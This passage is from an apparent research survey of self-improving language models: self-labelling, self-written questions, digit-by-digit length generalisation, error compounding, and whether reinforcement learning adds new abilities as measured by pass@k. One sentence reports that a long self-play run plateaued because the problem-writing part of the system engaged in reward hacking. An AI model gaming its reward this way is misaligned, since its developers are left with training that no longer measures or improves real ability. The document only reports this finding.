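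The closed loop achieved 62 per cent of the gain from true labels, both in a single round and with the curriculum. One round of training also raised the model's accuracy in judging 100 sample answers, half of them right, from 55 to 72 per cent. But even after the closed-loop curriculum, the model failed on about four in five of the hardest puzzles. Its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed over three closed-loop rounds, as we would expect from sharpening.

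The last row of the table is perhaps the most useful result for developers. Using the model's own labels for the easy stage and true labels for the harder one worked as well as using true labels throughout, so a developer with few reliable answers might save them for hard problems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that purely closed loops degrade but that no practical system needs to be purely closed. According to the survey, nobody has yet established how little outside information is enough.

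With a larger model, training without labels came closer to matching training with them. In a variant of the method, the model criticised and rewrote its answers, and the researchers trained it to prefer rewrites it judged right to the earlier versions it had judged wrong. This raised Gemma 3 12B's score from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent using true labels. On the hardest puzzles, its score rose from 24.4 to 27.5 per cent, slightly above the 27.0 per cent with true labels. The same method did not improve the version with 1 billion weights. Of 100 rewrites by the 4B model that Qi and colleagues examined, 27 corrected a wrong answer and 12 spoiled a right one. The 1B model spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

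This suggests that closed loops work better as models get stronger, but the 12B comparison supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to. True labels added only six points in that test, so there was little gain to lose by doing without them. The comparison also used only one round of labelled training, and the 4B model gained almost seven more points from a second labelled stage.

The method worked much less well outside logic puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions with no simple answer to check. The model's score fell from 89.2 to 89.0 per cent on GSM8K, but rose from 75.8 to 77.4 on a harder mathematics test and from 84.5 to 87.4 on problems involving tables. Doubling the training data produced little further improvement and lowered some scores. The researchers suspect that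 the model can't tell plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning on open-ended problems, though they can't rule out that the gains were small because the training problems were unlike the tests.

### Models that write the questions too

Some methods do without human-written questions as well. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, October 2026) reported one of the larger gains. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, received only the names of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra". For each topic, it wrote a question, a worked solution and an answer. It then solved the question again without seeing its first solution, and solved a paraphrase of the question. The researchers kept a question only if all three answers agreed. They also dropped questions that the model already answered consistently.

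The researchers used two versions of the model, a student that saw only the question and a teacher that also saw the model's solution. The student attempted the question, and they trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at each token rather than to copy the solution. The teacher's weights were a slowly moving average of the student's. This made the method tolerant of errors. When they removed the filters and replaced three-quarters of the answers with wrong ones, the model still ended 3.3 points above its starting score. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left it 4.4 points below.

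On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the full method raised accuracy from 37.5 to 47.7 per cent when the model answered without written reasoning. The same kind of training with human-written questions and solutions raised it to 49.6 per cent. When the model reasoned in writing first, it already scored 69.9 per cent, and self-training added only 1.2 points. Much of the gain without written reasoning may therefore come from teaching the model to answer directly what it could already answer by reasoning in writing. But self-training also improved results with written reasoning on GSM8K, from 72.7 to 80.9 per cent.

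The gains also stopped. MMLU accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent after three rounds to 47.7 after seven, but was 46.2 after both 12 and 20. Sick and colleagues write that the method "can only amplify existing knowledge", and that errors the model makes consistently still get through its checks. It is also hard to choose when to stop, because a developer without labelled test questions can't see that accuracy has peaked.

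Two earlier systems, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, differ in how the model's answers are judged. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as the first method in which a model writes both questions and answers with no outside grounding. In Absolute Zero, the model sets itself programming tasks, and a Python interpreter checks the results. Absolute Zero needs no human data for this stage of training, but it isn't a closed loop because the interpreter provides outside feedback.

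Sick and colleagues rebuilt R-Zero and applied it to Gemma 4 E2B without written reasoning. The model's average on three tests rose from 38.3 to 41.8 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent using their own method. Qi and colleagues tested a published Absolute Zero model built on Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 84.0 per cent on GSM8K, while Alibaba's own chat version scored 90.2 per cent. This comparison doesn't measure the gain from Absolute Zero, because its training began from the base model, not the chat version.

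Some systems of this kind do not level off early. *MM-Zero* (2026) trained models that handle both images and text, using no external data. An 8-billion-weight model improved from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent on visual mathematics after three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five. But longer runs can fail for reasons other than a lack of information. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that traces a plateau in long self-play to reward hacking by the part of the system that writes the problems.

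### Does a better model write better training data?

For the loop to speed up, an improved model would have to produce data that is more useful to its successor. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, tested this with the simple task of rephrasing. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a set of documents many times in different styles, then trained on the results. Its accuracy on questions about those documents rose by 16.6 per cent, compared with at most 3.5 per cent when it trained on the originals. Rephrasing made the information in the documents easier to learn.

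The benefit was much smaller when the questions were less closely tied to the text. Training on rephrased anatomy textbooks raised the model's score on an anatomy test by at most 3.0 per cent, whereas letting the model look up passages during the test raised its score by 12.6 per cent.

Kotha and colleagues then varied the model that rewrote the documents. For the 8-billion-weight student, replacing a 3-billion-weight rewriting model with an 8-billion-weight one added 3.8 per cent, but moving from 8 billion to 70 billion added only 1.2 per cent. Training the rewriting model on the documents first made no clear difference. Repeating this loop would therefore yield little more than the first pass, although the researchers leave open whether a better model would help more with a task more demanding than rephrasing.

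Writing new problems may be such a task. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) estimated how much a model with limited computation could learn from problems written by different models. Problems written by stronger models generally offered more to learn, though according to the paper, strengthening the writer alone can reduce how much there is to learn. When a single system went through repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information swung sharply up and down instead of rising steadily.

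## Can small steps beyond the training data add up?

A model trained on problems up to a certain difficulty can often solve some that are slightly harder. The next model, trained on those answers, may solve problems that are harder still. Zelikman and colleagues saw a small example of this when their model solved nine- and ten-digit sums without having trained on any. Many such steps could lead to a model that solves problems far harder than those people had answered for it, unless mistakes build up from one step to the next.

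### One more digit each round

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this with addition. The researchers used a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with only 14 million weights. They first trained it on 2 million correctly answered sums of numbers with 1 to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17-digit numbers, and the researchers added its answers to the training data without checking them. After another 1,500 training steps, the model answered 50,000 sums with 18-digit numbers, and the process continued with numbers one digit longer each round. The original sums stayed in the training data throughout.

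After 84 rounds, the model still added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, though nobody had given it a correct answer to any sum with numbers longer than 16 digits. The same method took a model from copying 10-digit strings to strings of more than 120 digits.

The addition model wrote its numbers backwards, units first, which makes the task easier because each digit of the answer then depends only on two digits of the question and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the question. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000.

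Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so a model could score well without handling them correctly. Lee and colleagues therefore tested these chains separately, after ten rounds that started from 10-digit sums. When numbers were written backwards, the model remained almost perfect even on chains of 20 carries, which did not appear in its training data. Accuracy on the longest chains fell to about 80 per cent when numbers were written in the usual order.

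### Harder tasks need a filter

When the researchers ran the whole process with numbers in the usual order, starting from 10 digits, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. The model's wrong answers were often too short because it dropped digits. The researchers began discarding answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch, and after 60 rounds the model was more than 98 per cent accurate on sums of up to 70 digits. This filter doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it relies on the fact that adding numbers of equal length gives answers of nearly equal length.

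Multiplication was harder. The model began with numbers of up to five digits and wrote out its intermediate steps. Going straight to multiplying two six-digit numbers worked badly, so the researchers lengthened one number at a time. After seven rounds without a filter, the model still got only 13.7 per cent of these multiplications right.

They then trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of the five agreed on it. On five-by-six multiplication, the models were right 31 per cent of the time on average, but 93.3 per cent of the answers that passed the vote were right. Combining the vote with the length filter gave almost perfect results on six-by-six multiplication after seven rounds, and on nine-by-nine after 31 rounds.

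Voting works here because a long multiplication can go wrong in so many ways that models rarely make the same mistake. But training five models takes five times the computation, and the vote discards many correct answers. If each model had an independent 31 per cent chance of being right on every question, at least four would be right on only 3.5 per cent of them. The real models' successes probably overlapped, so more answers would have passed. More data could not replace the filter, since a single model given five times as many unfiltered answers did worse than one given the normal amount.

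On mazes, the models learned from shortest paths of up to nine steps and progressed to about 30 steps when the researchers kept only answers that three models agreed on. Without this vote, the process collapsed. A program that checked every move worked about as well as the vote, but checking only that the path ended in the right place worked less well.

### How errors build up

Small losses compound over many rounds. If each round keeps 99 per cent of the previous round's accuracy, 43 per cent of the original accuracy is left after 84 rounds (0.99^84). If each round keeps 99.9 per cent, 92 per cent is left.

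This calculation assumes that every mistake passes to the next round in full. In practice, training may correct inherited mistakes or multiply them. We can represent both cases with a simple model, in which e is the share of wrong answers in one round's new data:

e_next = s + a × e

Here s is the rate of new mistakes, and a is the number of wrong answers that each current wrong answer causes in the next round. The table assumes s is 0.1 per cent.

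| Value of a | Wrong after 20 rounds | After 40 rounds | After 84 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 8.4% |
| 1.1 | 5.7% | 44% | total failure |

If a is below 1, errors level off at s/(1 − a). If a is above 1, they grow exponentially, which resembles what Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. A filter that stops nine out of ten wrong answers divides a by ten, so an a of 1.1 becomes 0.11. This would explain why tasks that collapsed without a filter could continue for dozens of rounds with one.

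To test how much error a model can tolerate, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the backwards-addition data after round 5 or round 20, then ran five more rounds. Accuracy stayed high until the share of wrong answers passed a threshold, then dropped sharply. The threshold was higher after round 20, so training on longer sums made the model more robust to errors.

The kind of mistake mattered too. Dropping digits or changing them by one, as the model itself tended to do, caused more damage than substituting random numbers of the right length. In a separate test, the model coped even when 80 per cent of the answers in its newest batch were random. The model can learn a pattern from its own mistakes but not from random ones. A loop can therefore tolerate many random errors but may fail because of a small, consistent bias.

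The model also memorised individual mistakes. Its accuracy on the sums it had once got wrong fell as the rounds continued, though this didn't necessarily stop it from learning longer sums.

### Taking longer steps

As training went on, the model could take longer steps. When Lee and colleagues added one digit per round, they measured how many lengths beyond its training data the model could handle with more than 99 per cent accuracy. This number grew roughly in line with the number of rounds. They then let the model train on all the lengths it could handle, and it progressed much faster. A similar schedule for multiplication cut the number of rounds needed to reach ten-by-ten from 41 to 19.

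If each round of training lets a model solve sums that are longer by a fixed fraction than those it has mastered, the length it can handle grows exponentially. At 10 per cent per round, it would get from 16 digits to 100 in about 20 rounds, compared with 84 rounds at one digit per round. Progress accelerates when measured in rounds, although longer sums also take more computation.

However, the researchers used test questions with known answers to find out how far beyond its training data the model could reliably go. Without such answers, a developer would need another way to estimate that limit, and exceeding it would add many mistakes to the training data.

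Lee and colleagues also tested backwards addition with two of Meta's pretrained Llama models, which have about 1 billion and 3 billion weights. Both reached longer sums in fewer rounds than the small model, and the larger one did best.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also proves mathematically that such steps can add up, for a single-layer transformer that tracks how something changes over a series of moves. One version of the task is like following a ball under shuffled cups. A model trained on short series of shuffles could handle only series longer by a constant factor. But when it trained on its own written reasoning for series of one length, it could solve series twice as long, and could then train on those. Ten doublings multiply the length by 1,024. The proof covers lengths up to a maximum fixed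 by the size of the problem, and experiments on the same artificial task agreed with it.

In all these tasks, a harder problem just needs more steps of a procedure the model already knows. Adding 100-digit numbers takes more steps than adding 16-digit numbers, but no new idea. A harder problem in mathematics or science may need a method the model has never used, and success with longer sums is little evidence that the model could solve it. Whether skill transfers between unlike tasks is a separate question.

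### Attempts with larger language models

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, came closest to repeating the experiment on varied problems. They took 20,000 maths problems with difficulty ratings and gave the model the answers to only 2,000 of the easier ones. After reinforcement learning on those, the model attempted each harder problem twice. The researchers treated matching answers as correct. When the answers differed, the model reconsidered, and the researchers left the most uncertain problems for a later round.

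| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on five maths tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None of this training | 38.5 |
| The 2,000 easy problems, with answers | 43.3 |
| Easy problems, then one round on harder ones | 45.3 |
| Two rounds | 46.6 |
| Three rounds | 50.6 |
| All 20,000 problems, with answers | 49.5 |

The model therefore did about as well with a tenth of the answers as with all of them. Its self-generated answers also became more accurate, and the problems it labelled became harder. The increase in difficulty is partly a result of the method, because each round removed the problems the model already answered consistently.

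More than nine-tenths of the third round's gain comes from six extra correct answers, four on a test with 30 questions and two on a test with 40. On MATH, a broader test, the model scored 79.0 per cent after both the first and third rounds. The experiment is good evidence that a model can use harder problems without an answer key, but weak evidence that the gains continue from round to round.

Agreement also becomes less useful as problems get harder. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 29,434 maths problems eight times each. On 9,218 of them, no more than six attempts agreed. The model has most to learn from these problems, but on 28 per cent of them no answer appeared in even half the attempts. On the rest of the 9,218, the most common answer was wrong 31 per cent of the time.

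A calculation in the same paper helps explain this. Suppose a solution has k steps, the model gets each step right with probability at most p, and any difference in a step changes the final answer. Two attempts then agree with probability at most p^k. With 20 steps and p = 0.9, that is 12 per cent. So errors compound within a single long solution as well as between rounds.

In Chen and colleagues' method, STONE, a model writes easier problems related to a hard one and keeps up to two that it answers consistently. A copy of the model is given the solutions to these easier problems and guides the model's training on the hard one. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-8B's average score on five maths tests rose from 43.6 to 66.3 per cent. A similar method that used correct solutions to the original problems reached only 52.0 per cent.

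That comparison makes STONE look better than it is. The method with correct solutions trained on shorter attempts, many of which stopped before reaching an answer. With the same training set-up on Google's Gemma 4 E4B, the two methods did about equally well. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-8B started at 76.1 per cent and STONE added only 3.1 points. Seeing the easier solutions also didn't make the model solve the original problems more often, so the gain may not come from building up step by step. In a different set-up, *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) found that good intermediate problems improve a model's chance of solving a hard one, though its training experiment was small.

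Longer runs have often stalled. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* describes 15 rounds of R-Zero, the system in which a model writes both questions and answers, on a model with 4 billion weights. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. By round 3, the new data contained almost nothing that wasn't in the previous round's data. R-Zero rewards the question-writer most when about half of the solver's answers agree. This keeps questions difficult for the current model, but a question can split the solver's answers without teaching it anything new.

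Other systems levelled off for different reasons. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models that learned to search for information peaked within about 50 training steps, and further rounds added little or nothing. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports that a model for geospatial reasoning improved from 63.2 to 71.3 per cent between its first and sixth rounds, by which time progress was slowing. The researchers then kept adding questions to the pool, which allowed the model to improve further, and concluded that the plateau came mainly from the fixed pool rather than from a limit of the method.

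These runs lasted at most 15 rounds, and some, such as MM-Zero, were still improving when they stopped. Nobody has yet shown a language model improving over dozens of rounds on varied problems, as Lee and colleagues' small model did on addition.

### Which kinds of work allow small steps?

The method needs tasks at closely spaced levels of difficulty, some success at the next level, and a way to remove errors faster than they build up.

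Closely spaced difficulty levels matter even when the answers are reliable. In Qi and colleagues' logic puzzles, training on small puzzles before larger ones raised accuracy about four points over mixing both sizes from the start, whether the model trained on its own labels or the true ones. Liu and colleagues prove that an easy-to-hard order gives better guarantees when the gaps between levels are moderate, the starting model is good enough and there are enough samples. Lee and colleagues could measure difficulty by counting digits, but they note that most real tasks have no agreed measure.

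Sometimes a model has no success at the next level. Lee and colleagues say that this happens with multiplication when the model has to give the answer directly. Having the model write out its intermediate work solved the problem, so a developer may be able to create smaller steps in difficulty by changing how the model does the task.

Coding meets these conditions fairly well. Developers can grade tasks by the size of the program or the time a skilled person would need, and tests catch many errors. Programs can also express a wide range of problems, which is one reason *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses them for the tasks its model sets itself. But tests miss some faults, such as code that works but is hard to maintain. If a model tends to make a fault that the tests never catch, each round of training may strengthen that tendency, and the addition experiments suggest that consistent mistakes are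 the most harmful.

Mathematics has the best filter because a proof checker is as reliable on hard theorems as on easy ones. Agreement between a model's attempts fails on hard problems, where filtering matters most. Competitions and textbooks also supply many problems graded by difficulty. The main obstacle is the gap between levels, since a theorem may depend on an idea that no easier problem teaches. Models could fill some of these gaps by writing their own intermediate problems.

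Research judgement, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, meets the conditions only in part. A model could predict which of two small experiments will work, run both, learn from the results, and move on to larger experiments as its predictions improved. But a research programme may take months and produce a single result that depends partly on luck. Asking several copies of a model to vote would remove random mistakes but not a shared preference for the wrong kind of project. Yu and colleagues say that extending their method to scientific research remains a challenge because such open-ended tasks lack verifiable rewards.

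Management probably suits iterated training least. We could grade the work by the size of a team or the length of a project, and a model that manages small projects well might have some success with larger ones. Removing errors is much harder, because a manager can't repeat the same year with a different decision, and the result also depends on colleagues, customers and competitors. A simulated company would allow repeated trials, but the model would also learn the simulation's mistakes. Real projects avoid this problem, but if each one takes a year to judge, the loop completes only one round a year, even with thousands of projects running at once.

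## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

A model can keep moving beyond its training data only if each round of training lets it solve new problems. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, which could make this possible, or only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give occasionally (the sharpening described earlier). If it only sharpens, the gains should run out once the model reliably does whatever the base model could do at all, and further progress would need a better base model or outside help. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, raises this possibility and asks whether the gains "will cap out soon".

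### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 per cent. For a whole test, researchers average these figures over the problems. Pass@1 is then ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

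Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and a base model has a 5 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the rest. Its pass@1 is 4 per cent and its pass@256 is 80 per cent. After training, it has a 60 per cent chance on each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30. Pass@1 rises to 42 per cent, but pass@256 falls to 70 per cent. The base model overtakes the trained model at about 40 attempts per problem.

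### Problems that teach nothing

The training method itself gives a reason to expect a limit. In group-based methods such as DeepSeek's, each answer to a problem receives an advantage, A_i, based on how its reward compares with the rest of the group. Training then moves the model's weights in the direction

Σ A_i × ∇ log p(y_i | x)

where y_i is the i-th answer to problem x, and ∇ log p(y_i | x) is the direction that makes that answer more likely most quickly. If m of the G answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and each wrong one −√(m/(G − m)). A single right answer among 16 gets about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26, so training pushes hard towards a rare success.

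The sum is zero when the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, and we call such a group silent. The probability that a group is silent is (1 − p)^G + p^G, which the table gives for groups of 16.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@256 | Silent groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 98% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 19% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost none |

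If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, it therefore learns from about one visit in seven. At 0.1 per cent, it learns from about one visit in 63. A problem that the model never solves provides no reward signal, however often it appears, but training on related problems can raise the model's chance of solving it.

### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic case for a limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, although narrower studies had found similar signs. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The models had 7 billion to 32 billion weights and came mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

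The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one or a few attempts at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every test. On Minerva, a maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

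Yue and colleagues also found that nearly every problem a trained model solved on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, was one its base model could solve too. For two of these problems, they calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that those solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. Two problems are a small sample, but this finding is consistent with the other results.

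By contrast, distillation, or training on a stronger model's written reasoning, improved a 7-billion-parameter model's results however many attempts it was allowed. The model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which supplied ways of reasoning that its base model lacked.

Even if the limit is real, these models were far from it. Yue and colleagues tested six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A better algorithm could make models much more reliable without creating any new abilities.

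Other experiments have given mixed results. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. Training nearly doubled pass@1, from 10.3 to 19.8 per cent, but after 256 attempts the trained model had solved 61.4 per cent of the problems and the base model 61.6 per cent. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), however, reports a lead of 13 to 30 points for the trained model that lasted up to 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues used several models released with *SimpleRL-Zoo*, so the disagreement probably comes more from the choice of model and test than from the training method.

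### Combining old skills

Base models have already been trained on a lot of ordinary mathematics and code, which may leave reinforcement learning little to add. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by training small models of 100 million weights from scratch, so that they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The models first learned from artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths.

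On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. The researchers then trained the models on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. Pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 per cent. Training on problems that were much too hard or already familiar worked less well. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

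A separate test changed the setting of the word problems but kept the underlying arithmetic the same. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over when simple examples from the new setting made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, but succeeded when they made up 1 per cent. It could build a great deal on limited exposure during pretraining, but it needed some exposure to start from.

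Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning adds the ability to combine skills. They taught a model functions with meaningless names, such as "func_16", that rearranged strings of letters. They then hid the definitions and asked it for the result of applying one function after another.

Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Adding problems with two functions also made the model much better at problems with three or more, which it hadn't trained on. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the two-function problems did not have this effect. The skill also carried over to a number puzzle, provided the model already knew the basic arithmetic.

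*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* includes pass@k results that help to explain the earlier findings. On problems with one function, the base model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model kept a large lead on problems with three or more. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning seems only to rerank the base model's existing answers when researchers test it on tasks that the base model already does well.

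Other work also suggests that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a model that learned to solve symbol puzzles that its base model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined task.

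*Composition-RL* (2026) tried the idea on larger models by joining two problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58 to 78 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable, but not that they could solve problems previously out of reach.

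Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) are more sceptical in *Select and Improve*. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model on arithmetic with made-up symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. The researchers taught one version of the model to work forwards, a second to work backwards, and a third to do both.

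Before reinforcement learning on longer problems, all three versions scored about 80 per cent. Afterwards, on those longer problems, the forwards-only version levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backwards-only version at about 50 per cent. The version that knew both methods passed 95 per cent, mainly because it learned which method suited each problem. The researchers saw no new method appear in any version.

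These results conflict less than the argument suggests. In the experiments where reinforcement learning extended what a model could do, the model already had the component skills and learned to use more of them in sequence. None of these experiments shows a model developing a component skill it lacked. Whether combining existing skills counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but the improvement matters a great deal in practice because many hard tasks consist of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order.

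### A few solutions from a teacher

A developer can also supply the missing component. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to make silent problems useful. They repeated three steps three times on five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each with 7 or 8 billion weights.

1. The model attempted each training problem up to 256 times, which showed how hard each problem was for that model.
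2. A teacher model wrote full solutions to a few problems that the model rarely or never solved, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them.
3. The researchers chose a range of difficulty that still included problems the model could sometimes solve, and ran ordinary group-based reinforcement learning on it.

Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models across the five models and three maths tests, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Before training, the models had failed to solve 538 test problems within 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. After training, they solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before.

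This doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can widen the range of problems a model can solve, because some of the new ability came from the teacher. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, distillation had already widened that range. Cai and colleagues compare their full method with the base model and with ordinary training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the teacher's solutions and how much from the choice of problems. However, the teacher wrote only 20 to 43 solutions per round, for a training set of roughly 1,900 problems, so if the solutions were responsible, a small number of them had a large effect.

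The averages also combine very different results, as ordinary training changed pass@256 by between −18 and +24 points, depending on the model and test. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the score on all three tests and beat the new method on two.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, whereas Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 20 per cent for the base version of the same model. If the test conditions lowered the scores, for example by cutting off long answers, some of the improvement may have come from learning to work within those conditions.

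The pace of progress depends partly on where the correct solutions come from. A developer with a small model can take them from a larger one, but a developer whose model is already the best available has to pay experts or find some other way to get the first correct solution. Paying experts for a few dozen solutions per round costs little for school mathematics, but could cost a lot for research problems that take an expert weeks.

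### Is pass@k a fair measure of ability?

Pass@k can make a base model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions. They found six AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5 per cent of the time and whose solutions they could clearly judge, and for five of the six, at least one solution was sound. The curves also cross in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing therefore explains at most part of their result.

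A rise in pass@256 doesn't prove that training created an ability either. If a model's chance of solving a problem goes from 0.2 to 2 per cent per attempt, its pass@256 goes from 40 to 99 per cent, although it could solve the problem all along. Even 256 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the problems that Cai and colleagues count as newly solvable.

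The measure can also miss what a model has learned. Zhang, Lu and colleagues combined the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B in a single program. The base model wrote the solution, but where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the program used the trained model's choice. These substitutions occurred at only about 4 per cent of positions but recovered 90.5 per cent of the trained model's improvement in pass@1.

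After 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. The combination's lead over the base model was about as large but statistically less certain. So training had taught the model useful choices that didn't show up in its own pass@256 score, probably because training had also made its solutions less varied.

The same experiments provide evidence against the simplest version of sharpening. Without any training, a sampling method that favours outputs the base model already rates as probable gave no consistent improvement on AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 per cent of the improvement from training. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut accuracy from 10 to 4.5 per cent. The researchers suggest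 that training may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong, but they didn't test this. In the successful solutions they examined, about three-quarters of the trained model's substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3 per cent were words such as "Wait".

Long tasks blur the distinction further. Suppose a model must complete 100 steps correctly to finish a task, and it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is below 1 per cent. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99 per cent, it completes the task 37 per cent of the time. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but it will seem to have a new ability to anyone who tests it on the whole task. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can also notice and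 correct their mistakes. Still, developers could make a lot of progress on work that takes hours or days by making existing skills more reliable.

### Longer training and larger models

Academic researchers may have stopped training too soon or used models that were too small. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Cai and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper, *ProRL*, as finding that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can increase the range of problems a model solves.

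*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest public evidence at large scale. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion weights and tracked pass@1024 during the early part of training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to rise. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening. However, if the model could already solve nearly all the test problems in 1,024 attempts, pass@1024 had little room to rise further, even if the model was still gaining new abilities.

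Tang and colleagues call the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve. The levelling-off fits this claim but doesn't establish it, because they did not vary what the model had seen in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested the claim more directly with small models, but found that further training could extend a skill well beyond the pretraining examples, as long as pretraining included some.

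The size of the base model made a large difference. After 3,600 steps, the trillion-weight model solved 89 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, while a model with 104 billion weights reached only 72 per cent after 5,200 steps. Developers can therefore raise a limit set by the base model by building a better one, although they have to pay for the pretraining each time.

Frontier companies train models on a much larger scale than most published experiments do. In May 2025, Redwood Research noted that OpenAI had reported using ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and guessed that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much as GPT-4's pretraining. The companies keep the base versions of these models private, so outsiders can't compare the two to see directly whether training created new abilities.

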